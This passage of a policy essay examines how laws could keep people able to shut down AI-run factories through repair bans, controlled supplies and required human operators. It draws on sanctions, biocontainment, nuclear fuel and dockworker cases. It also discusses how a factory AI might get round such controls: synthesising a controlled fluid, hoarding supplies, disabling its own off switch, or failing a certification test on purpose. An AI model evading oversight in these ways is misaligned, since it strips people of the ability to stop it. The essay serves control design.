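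Russian airlines have kept flying Western jets for more than four years without the manufacturers' support. Russia had 1,290 civilian aircraft in use when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to *Turbulent Times*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Dagaeva, 2023). Foreign companies had made 70% of them, and those planes carried 95% of the country's air traffic. Sanctions then banned the supply of aircraft and parts, Boeing and Airbus cut their links with Russian customers, and foreign repair firms such as Lufthansa Technik withdrew.

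Many people expected Russia's foreign fleet to decline rapidly. Western sources told Reuters that keeping modern jets in service would be a challenge within a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia starts stripping jetliners for parts as sanctions bite* (2022). The Russian government advised airlines to dismantle some planes so that two-thirds of the foreign fleet could keep flying until the end of 2025. By August 2022 the state-controlled airline Aeroflot was already taking parts from several jets, including an almost new Airbus A350. Dagaeva reported a forecast that Russia would have 70% of its foreign aircraft left by 2025.

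At first the airlines did better than that. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russian airlines continue operations with western-made fleet*, Airbus's chief executive said the airlines flew the company's jets more in the second half of 2022 than before the pandemic. In May 2023 they had 541 Western planes in service or under maintenance, about as many as before the war, allowing for 75 that foreign owners had repossessed.

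Indirect imports explain much of this. Reuters found in Russian customs records that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached the airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, according to The Business Standard's *How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air*. The parts came through middlemen in countries such as Tajikistan, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. In November 2022, a Ural Airlines Airbus landed in Yekaterinburg and stayed there. An American navigation device worth more than $250,000 arrived three days later, and the plane was carrying passengers again within another week. Oleg Panteleev, who heads a Moscow aviation think tank, told Reuters that airlines had found new supply channels within two or three months.

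They also stripped some planes for parts to keep others flying. The government legalised the practice, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) estimated that it had probably involved 25% to 30% of Russia's aircraft, though no precise data existed.

The strain became more visible in 2025. Russian airlines reported more than 800 equipment malfunctions that led to cancelled flights or emergency landings between January and late November, up from just over 200 in the same period of 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). The regulator still counted 1,088 of 1,135 commercial aircraft as airworthy, but its head warned that in the worst case the country could lose 339 aircraft over the next five years, 109 of them foreign-made.

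Deaths have not followed the same pattern. The Moscow Times' *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?* (2026) used data from JACDEC, a German airline safety company, on civilian aircraft that weigh more than 5.7 tons or have at least 19 seats. JACDEC recorded an average of 66 minor and serious incidents a year since 2022, a clear increase. But the number of destroyed aircraft stayed fairly steady, and deaths remained close to their ten-year average of about 30 a year. JACDEC's chief executive attributed part of the increase in incidents to better public information, while another safety specialist suspected that airline workers leave many incidents unreported.

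By June 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were not flying. Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026), citing calculations by the newspaper Kommersant, puts the share at 19.3%, about double the normal rate. The Aeroflot group had about 10% of its planes out of service, which experts consider normal, while the other airlines had 93 of 322. S7, the largest private airline, could not fly 33 of its 104 planes, mostly because of engine problems. Experts told Kommersant that having even a third of a fleet grounded was "not a bad result" after nearly five years of sanctions.

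The differences between airlines fit the calculation about shared parts. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that airlines with many newer Western planes have had the most trouble getting engines, parts and maintenance. Pobeda, a low-cost airline in the Aeroflot group, had all 42 of its Boeing 737s flying. The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia's Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2024) reports that in November 2024 engine trouble had grounded 34 of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo-family jets. Those jets had engines from the American manufacturer Pratt & Whitney, which had found a defect in the metal of certain parts. Taking parts from one jet to repair another is little use when both have the same engine fault.

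Sanctions did not cause all of this. Problems with the same type of engine grounded 648 aircraft worldwide at the peak in March 2025, 28% of all those that used it, according to IATA's *亟需紧急行动 缓解发动机 MRO 瓶颈* (2026). Still, ch-aviation's *Russia's S7 Airlines to decommission neo fleet* reports that the head of Russia's aviation regulator confirmed that sanctions were hampering work on S7's engines.

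Passenger numbers are a less reliable measure. Traffic fell in 2025 as the fleet shrank, and airlines brought old aircraft back into service, according to Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026). But a 7% fall in the summer of 2026 coincided with daily drone attacks that disrupted dozens of airports (The Moscow Times, *Russian Summer Air Travel Fell Amid Surge in Daily Drone Attacks*, 2026).

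In October 2026 Russia proposed that Vietnamese airlines lease it planes with crews and maintenance included, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). Since the planes would be Airbus or Boeing jets, the Vietnamese airlines would risk sanctions themselves.

In June 2026, Russia's large airlines still had 81% of their planes flying under these sanctions. If nobody had repaired the robots in the example factory for as long as the sanctions had lasted, only about 38% of them would still have worked. The main reason for the difference is probably that Russia lost official parts and foreign repair services but kept its own mechanics, who could fit a smuggled part or move an engine from one plane to another. Robots that could repair one another would give a factory the same resilience. A maintenance rule that controlled parts but allowed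 such robots would therefore probably cause several years of worsening service rather than a shutdown.

### When the technicians leave

Iran's F-14 fighters are a closer test of what happens when skilled people leave. Iran received 79 of these American jets and ten years of spare parts in the 1970s, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). After the 1979 revolution, the American technicians left and the United States banned the sale of parts. One Iranian pilot recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats* that many Iranian technicians left with the Americans, and that the new regime jailed some of those who stayed and murdered several.

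When fighting with Iraq began in September 1980, most of Iran's 77 surviving F-14s could not fly or had radars that did not work. About a dozen were back in service within days. Iran then tried to keep about 60 operational, but the number fell to 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986. Smithsonian magazine attributes the decline to heavy flying and a lack of qualified maintenance staff, and rejects the common belief that a shortage of parts caused it.

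American intelligence estimates were much lower. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* put the number at 14 to 20 at the end of 1983 and noted that Iran was stripping other planes for parts. According to The Space Review, a CIA study in September 1984 counted 10 to 15 operational aircraft among the remaining 70. The Smithsonian account relies heavily on Iranian pilots, who had reason to be proud of their record, while the CIA was observing from outside and could have missed aircraft. The two sources may also have defined "operational" differently.

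These estimates imply that between 14% and 57% of the remaining jets were usable about five years after the revolution. The example factory would have 33% of its robots left after five years without repair. The similarity is partly coincidence, since Iran was fighting a war and never stopped repairing its planes. But both figures suggest a decline over years, and Iran's large stock of parts did not prevent the decline of its fleet.

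Experience with a particular machine also mattered. The CIA's *Iran*, an assessment made after the revolution, found that Iran had more technicians for its older F-4 and F-5 fighters than for the F-14, and that they were more experienced, mainly because the older planes had been in the country for more than ten years. Russia has also had more trouble with its newer jets. This suggests that refusing to do maintenance has the most effect when a machine is new and few people understand it. A robot factory might depend less on outside specialists as its own staff, or its AI, learned the work.

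Iran also got parts through brokers and front companies, copied some components and bought stolen ones. Before leaving, American technicians had sabotaged 16 of its Phoenix missiles, and Iran later repaired all of them with parts stolen from the US Navy. When the Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them shredded to keep their components from Iran. A law that reserved robot parts for licensed people would similarly have to cover scrapped robots. The Austrian aviation analyst Tom Cooper believes that about 10 of Iran's F-14s were still operational when the 2026 war began, 47 years after the revolution. Israel said in March that it had destroyed several, but Cooper thinks some of the targets were wooden decoys.

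Iran's experience now helps Russia. Iranian workshops have repaired landing gear for Russian airliners but have made limited progress in repairing engines, according to *Sanctions Ground Over a Third of Russia's Long-Haul Passenger Planes*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

In October 2022, the American rules that set the first limits on AI chips also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Toolmakers such as Lam Research and KLA withdrew engineers from Chinese factories, including those of Yangtze Memory, a leading maker of memory chips. Advanced production in China continued. In August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone whose main chip, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, was more advanced than the rules allowed Americans to support.

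The case is weak evidence about how fast a factory fails without maintenance, because the Chinese factories kept their own engineers and the ban covered only advanced production. It is more useful as a model for drafting laws. A ban on servicing chipmaking machines affects machines that a factory already owns, while a ban on selling them affects only future purchases. A legislature could likewise use a maintenance rule to cover robots sold before it passed the law.

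### The conflict with the right to repair

Right-to-repair laws give owners and independent mechanics access to the parts, manuals and software they need to fix a machine. Campaigners for these laws want to end dependence on authorised repairers, whereas a maintenance rule would deliberately create dependence on licensed ones.

The best-known American dispute involves Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, and the states of Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere in January 2025. The Commission alleged that Deere supplied the fully functional version of its repair software only to authorised dealers, so farmers had to use those dealers for many repairs and paid more as a result. Deere denied breaking the law. In June 2025 a federal judge rejected Deere's request to end the case early.

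If the Commission's account is right, Deere's software created the kind of dependence that a maintenance rule would require. A farmer may own the tractor, the tools and the spare part but still have to wait for a dealer to diagnose the fault.

Airlines have a similar complaint about aircraft engines. IATA's *Urgent action needed to ease engine MRO bottlenecks* calls for fair access to the parts, repair information and tools that independent workshops need. It recommends IATA's agreement with the engine maker CFM, signed in 2018 and renewed in January 2026, as a model. Airlines are short of repair capacity, and a law that allowed only a small group to repair robots could cause the same problem.

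The two aims are partly compatible. Right-to-repair laws mainly govern which people may repair a machine, while a maintenance rule requires that a person do the work. A legislature could let any qualified person repair a robot, require manufacturers to sell that person parts and tools at a fair price, and still forbid robots to do repairs. The example factory could then hire technicians from any firm.

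Whether to make repair information public is a harder question. If manufacturers had to publish complete manuals and diagnostic software, people could learn to repair the robots, but so could an AI. Keeping the information secret would slow the AI down, though probably not for long if the factory's cameras could record technicians at work. A legislature that required publication would have to rely more on the ban on robots servicing robots, and on inspectors who could detect violations.

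The power to refuse maintenance would depend on who was able to do it. If only the manufacturer's technicians could repair the robots, the manufacturer could stop every factory that used them, and might use that power to raise prices. It might also be unwilling to stop a dangerous factory that was a good customer. If thousands of independent technicians could do the work, no single company would have that power, but a refusal would fail if enough of them kept working. This can easily happen. When governments persuaded or compelled large suppliers to stop supplying Russia's airlines, small middlemen took over part of the trade. A right-to-repair law for robots would therefore make it harder for one company to abuse its position, but also harder for people to act together to stop a factory.

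## Requiring that people control a needed supply

If people refuse to repair a factory, it may take years to stop, but a shortage of something that every machine uses up would stop all the machines at about the same time. A legislature could therefore require a facility to rely on an ingredient, part or fuel that it cannot make and that people supply in limited amounts.

Suppose the robots in the example factory need a joint fluid that only a human-run plant makes, and the storeroom holds a 90-day supply, the same as its stock of spare parts. If the plant stops deliveries, all 1,000 robots stop after 90 days. If the law lets the factory keep only a week's supply, they stop within a week. The owner could make the 90-day supply last 900 days, or about two and a half years, by running only 100 robots.

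As with maintenance, the evidence is indirect and comes from other fields: planned industry on the Moon, genetically engineered bacteria and nuclear fuel.

### Closure and the lunar factory

Closure is the share of parts, materials and energy that a production system makes for itself. A supply rule works by keeping closure below 100%. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports on a NASA study from the summer of 1980 in which one team tried to do the opposite. The team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil, with as little as possible supplied from Earth.

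The team divided closure into matter, energy and information. A factory could make all its own parts and still depend on people for power or instructions. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that 90% to 96% matter closure was attainable. The remaining 4% to 10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

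The team also calculated how much soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. Full closure would take 2,984 kilograms of soil if the machinery had the same mix of 84 chemical elements as American industry, or 45 kilograms if the factory were redesigned to use only 18 elements. Every version the team examined reached 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms. Because the last few percent required so much more soil, the team thought it might be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and import the rest.

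These figures suggest that an owner who cares only about cost may keep some dependence even if no law requires it. But the 18-element factory needs far less soil because its designers avoided rare materials, and a robot maker could likewise remove the dependence by designing robots that don't need whatever material a legislature had chosen to control.

Whoever supplies the vitamin parts would have a good deal of power over growth. At 95% closure, each new 100-ton factory needs 5 tons from Earth. If the number of factories doubles every year, there are 512 in the tenth year, and doubling them again takes 2,560 tons of parts. Without that shipment, growth stops, but the existing factories can keep running until their vitamin parts wear out. A rule that people must control the supply of parts therefore lets them limit expansion quickly but production only slowly. Control over a needed fuel or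 fluid can let them stop production quickly too.

A law requiring that people control a needed supply would have to name the item and require evidence that the factory could not run without it. Writing closure into law as a percentage would not ensure this. If every robot factory had to buy at least 5% of its materials, by weight, from human-run firms, an owner could comply by buying plain steel, which the factory could easily make or replace. Another factory might import only 1% of its materials but be unable to run without them because they are computer chips.

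Freitas and Gilbreath describe other methods of human control. The factory's instructions could include a command to stop after a set number of copies, or people on Earth could send a signal to cut the power to one factory or all of them. The team expected cutting the power to be fairly easy because a factory, unlike a living thing, generates its energy in a few central places. But a machine that can repair itself may also be able to rewire itself. The team asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable its own off switch, which it called the unpluggability problem. It concluded that such a machine would need at least four abilities (forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware) but did not know whether these would be enough.

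The main advantage of a supply rule over a built-in off switch is that a capable machine can reach a switch inside itself, but it would have to find or make a missing ingredient.

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has a design for a lunar self-replicating machine that imports table salt from Earth, an arrangement he calls the "salt contingency". Whoever ships the salt could in principle stop the machine from multiplying. But lunar soil contains chlorine, at about 26 parts per million according to the NASA team's figures, so a machine would have to process at least 39 tons of soil to extract a kilogram. Replacing the salt on the Moon would therefore be difficult but not impossible. And if the machine could recover the salt after each use, a small stock might last a long time.

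Dependence on Earth may also be temporary by design. Later plans for lunar industry would land as little as 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years, starting with machines that cannot fully copy themselves. The industry would gradually produce a larger share of what it needs until it needs nothing from Earth. A legislature that relied on the early shortages to keep people in control would have to forbid the later steps.

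### Artificial vitamins for self-replicating machines

The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, treated the vitamin as a safeguard rather than an inconvenience. In February 1999 it brought researchers to Monterey, California, to write guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, which would build things by controlling individual molecules. They worried about tiny machines that might copy themselves without limit. In the 2000 version, they recommended that such machines depend absolutely on a single artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins" that "don't exist in any natural environment".

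The guidelines also listed other safeguards. A machine might need a broadcast signal to copy itself, or carry a date after which it would stop. Designers could encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it, preventing the machine from evolving. The guidelines were voluntary, though the group hoped a later version could become the basis for enforceable law.

In a later draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) called reliance on an exotic substance a "vitamin architecture" and recommended combining it with other controls. He thought responsible organisations could make such machines as safe as they liked, but accepted that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get round most built-in controls. He added that governments can partly control nuclear weapons by restricting access to uranium and plutonium, whereas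 mature nanotechnology could run on carbon, which is everywhere.

Needing a vitamin that does not exist in nature would stop a simple machine that escaped into a forest, but it might not stop an industrial economy. If the AI running the example factory knew enough chemistry and had access to a laboratory, it could try to make the artificial joint fluid itself. Requiring a substance that is absent from nature is therefore too weak a test for a factory. The law would need to require a substance that neither the factory nor any other machines it could trade with could make.

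### Bacteria that need a laboratory

Jacobstein modeled the guidelines on rules for genetic engineering that already included a dependency with a numerical test. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to put genes from one species into another, usually the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and some feared that a modified strain might escape and spread. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. These were not law. At first they bound only NIH-funded research (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but other federal agencies then agreed to require them of the researchers they funded. Privately funded laboratories were free to ignore them, but according to Jacobstein many continued to submit their plans for review.

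The guidelines combined physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, with biological containment, meaning bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. For riskier experiments, researchers had to use a system called EK2. Under specified laboratory conditions meant to represent the natural environment, no more than one in 100 million of its bacteria could preserve the inserted DNA, either by surviving or by passing it to other organisms. The developer submitted test data, and NIH decided whether to certify the strain. A still higher level, EK3, required independent tests in animals to confirm the laboratory results.

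Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, developed the best-known certified strain, χ1776. It is an auxotroph, an organism that cannot make some compound it needs. According to the review *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, χ1776 must receive diaminopimelic acid and either thymine or thymidine. *E. coli* uses thymine or thymidine to make DNA and the acid to build its cell wall, so growing cells burst without the acid.

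A bacterium can escape such a dependency if a mutation restores the missing ability. Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, recommends deleting whole genes or making two separate changes to the same function, so that a single mutation is unlikely to restore it. A bacterium can also escape by finding the nutrient outside the laboratory, and the patent acknowledges that thymine is more common in nature than thymidine.

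Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, measured both kinds of escape. They removed the gene that *E. coli* needs to make diaminopimelic acid. After seven days without the acid, about nine in a billion cells had formed colonies, just inside the NIH limit. Removing the gene for making thymine as well barely changed the rate. But both strains multiplied rapidly in a broth containing the remains of other *E. coli*, because the dead cells supplied the compounds the strains could not make. A strain could therefore meet the NIH limit and still grow among dead bacteria.

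### Synthetic nutrients

To prevent this, Mandell and colleagues made *E. coli* depend on bipA, an artificial amino acid not known to occur in the environment. Cells build proteins from amino acids by reading the genetic code three letters at a time. The researchers took a strain in which one three-letter sequence no longer had a function and made that sequence code for bipA. They then used a computer to search 13,564 positions in 112 essential proteins for places where bipA would fit but ordinary amino acids would not. The redesigned proteins should fold properly only if the cell had bipA.

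Some early versions escaped, and the researchers sequenced their DNA to find out how. Seven of the sequenced escapees carried a redesigned form of the enzyme adenylate kinase, and all seven had mutations affecting Lon, a protein that destroys badly folded proteins. With less of that destruction, the cells could apparently survive on enzymes that contained the wrong amino acid and worked poorly. A factory might similarly use a worse fluid and replace joints more often.

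The researchers responded by making it harder for ordinary amino acids to take bipA's place. They also combined two redesigned enzymes, one that could work to some extent with leucine and another that could do so with tryptophan, so a mutation that helped one was less likely to help the other. In the best strains, they found no escapees in 14 days, using a test that could have detected 2.2 in a trillion cells. The escape rate was therefore at least 4,500 times lower than NIH's limit. These strains also failed to grow on the remains of other bacteria.

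A legislature could likewise combine dependencies that have different workarounds. If the example factory needed two fluids that the same chemical plant could make, an owner who built that plant would escape both dependencies. Two inputs from unrelated industries would be harder to replace, just as the two enzymes were harder to rescue than the two natural nutrients.

Bacteria can also acquire genes from their neighbours. Mandell and colleagues mixed their strains with ordinary *E. coli* that could donate DNA, and some cells lost their dependency this way. But in the strains with several dependencies, all the cells that escaped after 50 minutes of mixing carried the donor's version at all 23 places the researchers checked, so they had escaped only by replacing much of their engineered genome. This route might be easier for a factory, which could buy a robot design that never needed the fluid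 and phase out the old robots.

Other synthetic dependencies have had mixed results. A strain that required a different artificial amino acid produced one escapee for about every 71,000 cell divisions, according to *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid*. For 18 strains that needed the drug theophylline, *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports escape rates of 1.8 to 29 per million cells, though most were at the test's detection limit, so the true rates may be lower. Hoffmann and Cai (2024), in *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch*, got the escape rate below one in 100 million with yeast that needs the hormone estradiol. Theophylline occurs in tea, and animals excrete estradiol, so neither dependency is as secure outside the laboratory as dependency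 on a compound that doesn't occur in nature.

### What an escape rate can and cannot tell a regulator

NIH's limit was useful because it gave developers a clear target and let NIH reject a strain without proving that it was dangerous. A strain exactly at the limit could still produce 10,000 escapees in a litre of dense culture, which can hold about a trillion bacteria. Whether that matters depends partly on how well the escapees compete with other bacteria. When Mandell and colleagues put escapees from one of their doubly dependent strains with ordinary *E. coli*, the ordinary bacteria took over within eight hours, even though the escapees had initially outnumbered them a hundred to one.

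Factories that evaded a supply rule might also compete poorly if the substitute was expensive. This is a reason to keep the official supply cheap and reliable, because an owner who could easily buy the joint fluid would have less reason to spend money on doing without it.

Unlike bacteria, which escape their dependency by chance, the AI in a factory could deliberately look for a substitute for the fluid, and one success could spread to every other factory as a file. An acceptable escape rate per machine would therefore mean little. A regulator might instead give an AI a test factory, a research budget and a fixed period without the fluid, and certify the dependency only if the AI failed to replace it. The result would apply only to the AI tested, so the regulator would have to repeat the test for more capable ones, any of which might fail deliberately.

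Even a successful rule can lose support. According to National Library of Medicine material, Curtiss came to regard experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the family of laboratory strains that includes χ1776, as harmless, and called for looser containment. NIH relaxed its guidelines over the years as the feared accidents did not happen. That was probably sensible for bacteria, whose risks researchers could study in small experiments. But a long period without trouble from autonomous factories might mean either that they were safe or only that they still needed people.

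### American fuel for Tarapur

Nuclear fuel shows what can happen when a government, instead of a laboratory, controls the supply and the user is determined to carry on. In a 30-year agreement made in 1963, the United States agreed to provide enriched uranium for two reactors that General Electric was to build at Tarapur, north of Bombay. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that splits easily. The reactors need a higher concentration, and India had no plant to produce it. India promised to use American fuel, accept inspections at Tarapur and not extract plutonium from the used fuel without American consent.

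In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada, not from Tarapur. Canada soon ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but the United States kept sending fuel to Tarapur, with delays. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made American nuclear exports to countries such as India conditional on inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India refused the inspections. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected two fuel shipments in 1980, President Jimmy Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block the fuel, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow it.

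The United States hesitated partly because the agreement also bound India. Indian officials argued that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would be free to reprocess the used fuel and extract its plutonium. The United States could therefore lose control over Tarapur by withholding fuel. In 1982, eight years after the test, the two governments settled the dispute by letting France supply the fuel while inspections continued. France did so for about a decade. China took over in the mid-1990s, and Russia sent fuel in 2001 despite American objections. The reactors were still running long after the original agreement had expired.

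India also worked to reduce its need for enriched uranium. Its engineers tried a fuel at Tarapur that mixed uranium with plutonium. More importantly, most of the reactors India built later used a heavy-water design that runs on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. The NASA team's 18-element factory relies on the same strategy of changing the machine so that it no longer needs materials that are hard to get.

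Pressure from many suppliers together had more effect, though it took decades. After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 1992 adopted a rule against most nuclear sales to countries that did not accept inspections of all their facilities. By 2008 a shortage of Indian uranium was keeping India's reactors well below full output. That year the group exempted India from the rule after India agreed to open 14 reactors to inspection. India kept its nuclear weapons and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The suppliers won a concession because of the shortage, but they gave up most of what they had originally asked for.

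### Forbidding enrichment or supplying the fuel

Governments have used both kinds of rule to keep civilian reactors from contributing to weapons. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. This limit on a whole country's capabilities keeps it dependent on imported fuel, but it can buy from any willing supplier, so no single exporter can shut down its reactors by withholding fuel.

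A 2005 agreement made Iran's Bushehr reactor dependent on Russia, which was to supply the fuel and take it back after use. Returning the used fuel keeps Iran from accumulating material that contains plutonium and lets Russia compare what it delivered with what came back. But the agreement covered only one reactor and did not stop Iran from developing enrichment elsewhere. Iran resumed enriching uranium in 2006, five years before Bushehr first supplied electricity.

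A ban on enrichment fails if the country builds a hidden plant, so inspectors have to look everywhere for one. A supply agreement fails if another exporter supplies the fuel, as happened at Tarapur, or if the customer learns to make it. A rule requiring that people supply a factory's joint fluid would be easier to defend if the law also forbade the factory to make the fluid, but inspectors would then have to look for fluid plants.

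Take-back would also be useful for factories. If the robots had to return used fluid before receiving more, the owner would find it harder to recycle the fluid secretly or report false needs. Without take-back, hoarding is easy, because a factory that received 10% more fluid than it used would save a tenth of a day's supply each day and double its 90-day stock in about two and a half years.

Making a supply reliable makes it harder to use as leverage. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency opened a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose deliveries fail for reasons other than their own rule-breaking. The reserve reduces a country's need for its own enrichment plant, but it also protects the country from a supplier who withholds fuel unfairly. A similar reserve of joint fluid would reassure factory owners, but it would provide leverage only if the people in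 charge of it also withheld fluid when suppliers had good reason to refuse deliveries.

### Which supplies could people withhold?

Suppliers can stop a factory by refusing to supply it only if they act together, the factory has no substitute available, and its stock runs out before it can find one. A factory with 90 days of stock can withstand a refusal if it finds a substitute in two months, but not if developing one takes a year. Russian airlines found new sources of aircraft parts within two or three months, so a stock as large as the example factory's might have lasted until then.

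Few ordinary industrial inputs meet all three conditions. Electricity is hard to store in large amounts, so a factory without its own generators would stop almost at once if its supply were cut off. But the robots could install solar panels and batteries, and the owner would have a good commercial reason to do so. Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace because only a few companies can make them. But they last for years, so withholding new ones would limit a factory's growth long before the chips already in use wore out. Reactor fuel is hard for most countries to make, but a reactor may run for a year or more between deliveries, and fuel for several years takes up little space.

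An artificial consumable might work better, because its designers could choose one that spoils quickly and is difficult to copy. If a fluid decomposed after 10 days, the owner couldn't build up a 90-day stock, even if the records were inaccurate. But any late delivery could then halt production, so owners would want several suppliers. If ten companies could each meet the factory's needs, and each independently had a 90% chance of joining a refusal to supply it, the chance that all ten would join would be only about 35%. A single public supplier could act more decisively, but a strike, an accident or a corrupt official there could stop every factory that used the fluid.

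People would also have to keep control of the supplier. If the fluid plant's owner replaced its workers with robots, the factory would still comply with a rule that only forbade it to make its own fluid, and the two plants together could then run without people. A supply rule would therefore have to cover the fluid's production from raw materials onward and specify which steps people must continue to perform.

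## Requiring a person on site or a human decision

A law can also require people to take part in running a facility, such as a driver in the cab, an attendant on the factory floor or an official who approves each decision. These are mostly rules about authorization, because the machines are not allowed to operate unless the person is there or agrees. Ports, railways and employers already work under such rules, so there is more direct evidence about them than about rules on repair or supply. They are also the easiest to satisfy by giving someone a role that matters only on paper.

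### The dockworkers' contract

The most detailed example is a labour contract between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union for dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. Their *Master Contract*, which runs from October 2024 to September 2030, forbids "fully-automated" terminals and container-handling equipment, and defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction".

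Taken alone, this definition has the same weakness as RAND's suggested ban on "completely autonomous" hazardous production, since one person pressing a button would satisfy either. The previous contract already contained the phrase, as FreightWaves' *ILA* reported, and the two sides still clashed over automation before that contract ended.

In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) called off talks on a new contract because APM Terminals and the shipping line Maersk were using an automatic gate system. The system was first identified at the port of Mobile, Alabama. ILA (2024) said it processed trucks without union labour and called this a clear violation of the existing contract. S&P Global (2024) reported that APM Terminals rejected the charge.

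A terminal's gate shows how hard it is to decide where the human interaction has to happen. Truck drivers pass through the gate and people operate the cranes behind it, so an employer could describe the terminal as run by people even though it no longer had a gate clerk. Under the present wording, a gate might not count as container-handling equipment. The union's executive vice president, Dennis Daggett, had told members a year earlier that they needed "ironclad language and the actual intent of that language in writing".

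The old contract expired on September 30, 2024, and about 45,000 dockworkers walked out the next day. The walkout stopped container and vehicle handling at 36 ports in 14 major hubs from New England to Texas, according to FreightWaves' *Port strike ends as ILA, USMX agree on hefty wage hike*. Quartz cited an estimate by the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation, that the affected facilities handled about 51% of the country's port capacity. The strike was the first on the East Coast since 1977 and lasted three days, according to Axios' *Port workers reach tentative deal to end strike* (2024). Anderson and D'Innocenzio (2024), in *The US could have seen shortages and higher retail prices*, wrote that a shutdown of more than a few weeks could have caused nationwide shortages.

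This works much faster than a refusal to repair could. The dockworkers could do it because the terminals did not work without them, because employers could not quickly find 45,000 replacements, and because one union coordinated the walkout. The ban on full automation helped to keep the dockworkers necessary, but it did not create any of these conditions.

The union used its power for its own members. It ended the strike in return for a tentative agreement on wages and an extension of the old contract to January 15, 2025, which left automation unsettled. *Zero automation tolerance* (Angell, 2024) reports that the union halted talks again in November because USMX had proposed language on semi-automated equipment. A government that relied on workers to stop dangerous machines would have to ask whether they would strike for that reason and whether they would be allowed to. The new contract contains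 a no-strike clause, so for most purposes the union has given up the right to strike until 2030.

### What the employers accepted in 2025

Nearly 99% of the union's voting members ratified the new contract in February 2025, according to *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* (Schuler, 2025). The contract keeps the vague ban on full automation but adds much more exact terms, and a legislature could learn more from these than from the main definition.

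Employers may not use any remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. They may install remotely operated cranes in the yards where containers are stacked, but an operator must control the vertical and horizontal movement of cargo when the crane serves ships or trucks. When a terminal is handling ships and trucks at once, it needs at least one operator for each of these yard cranes. If it is handling only ships, the local union and employers negotiate the number of operators, and both national organisations must approve it. The clause sets no minimum for quieter times, when cranes might only be rearranging the stacks.

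The ratio prevents the simplest way of making the operator's role nominal, putting one person in charge of more and more cranes, but it does not specify how much the operator must do. The contract commits both sides to technology that assists operators. According to an appendix, people can place containers with gaps as small as two inches if they have cameras, alignment guides and controls that stop the load from swinging. As this equipment improves, the operator could end up just confirming movements that the crane has already calculated. The requirement of "control" would then need a more precise definition.

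Before buying new technology, an employer must tell the union what it does, how many people it needs and what work it changes. The local parties then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute before it goes to binding arbitration. If each stage takes its full time, the process lasts about seven months plus the hearing. The union can delay semi-automation and bargain over it, but cannot veto it.

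The ban on buying first may be the most useful term for anyone who wants to preserve shutdown leverage. Without the ban, a terminal could buy a complete autonomous system, keep people beside it only because the contract required them, and switch to the system on the first day of a strike.

Enforcement also depends on the terminal's need for dockworkers. The union can demand an audit by an outsider whom both sides choose. A terminal that has broken the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour. Withholding labour is a severe sanction if the terminal still needs dockworkers. But if it had secretly managed to do without them, only the daily payment would matter, and a busy terminal might be willing to pay it.

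West Coast employers have gone further. At the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, autonomous trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. S&P Global reported that the West Coast union's tentative 2023 contract specified how many mechanics would work at automated terminals. These mechanics would have only the slower leverage of withholding maintenance.

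### Two people on a train

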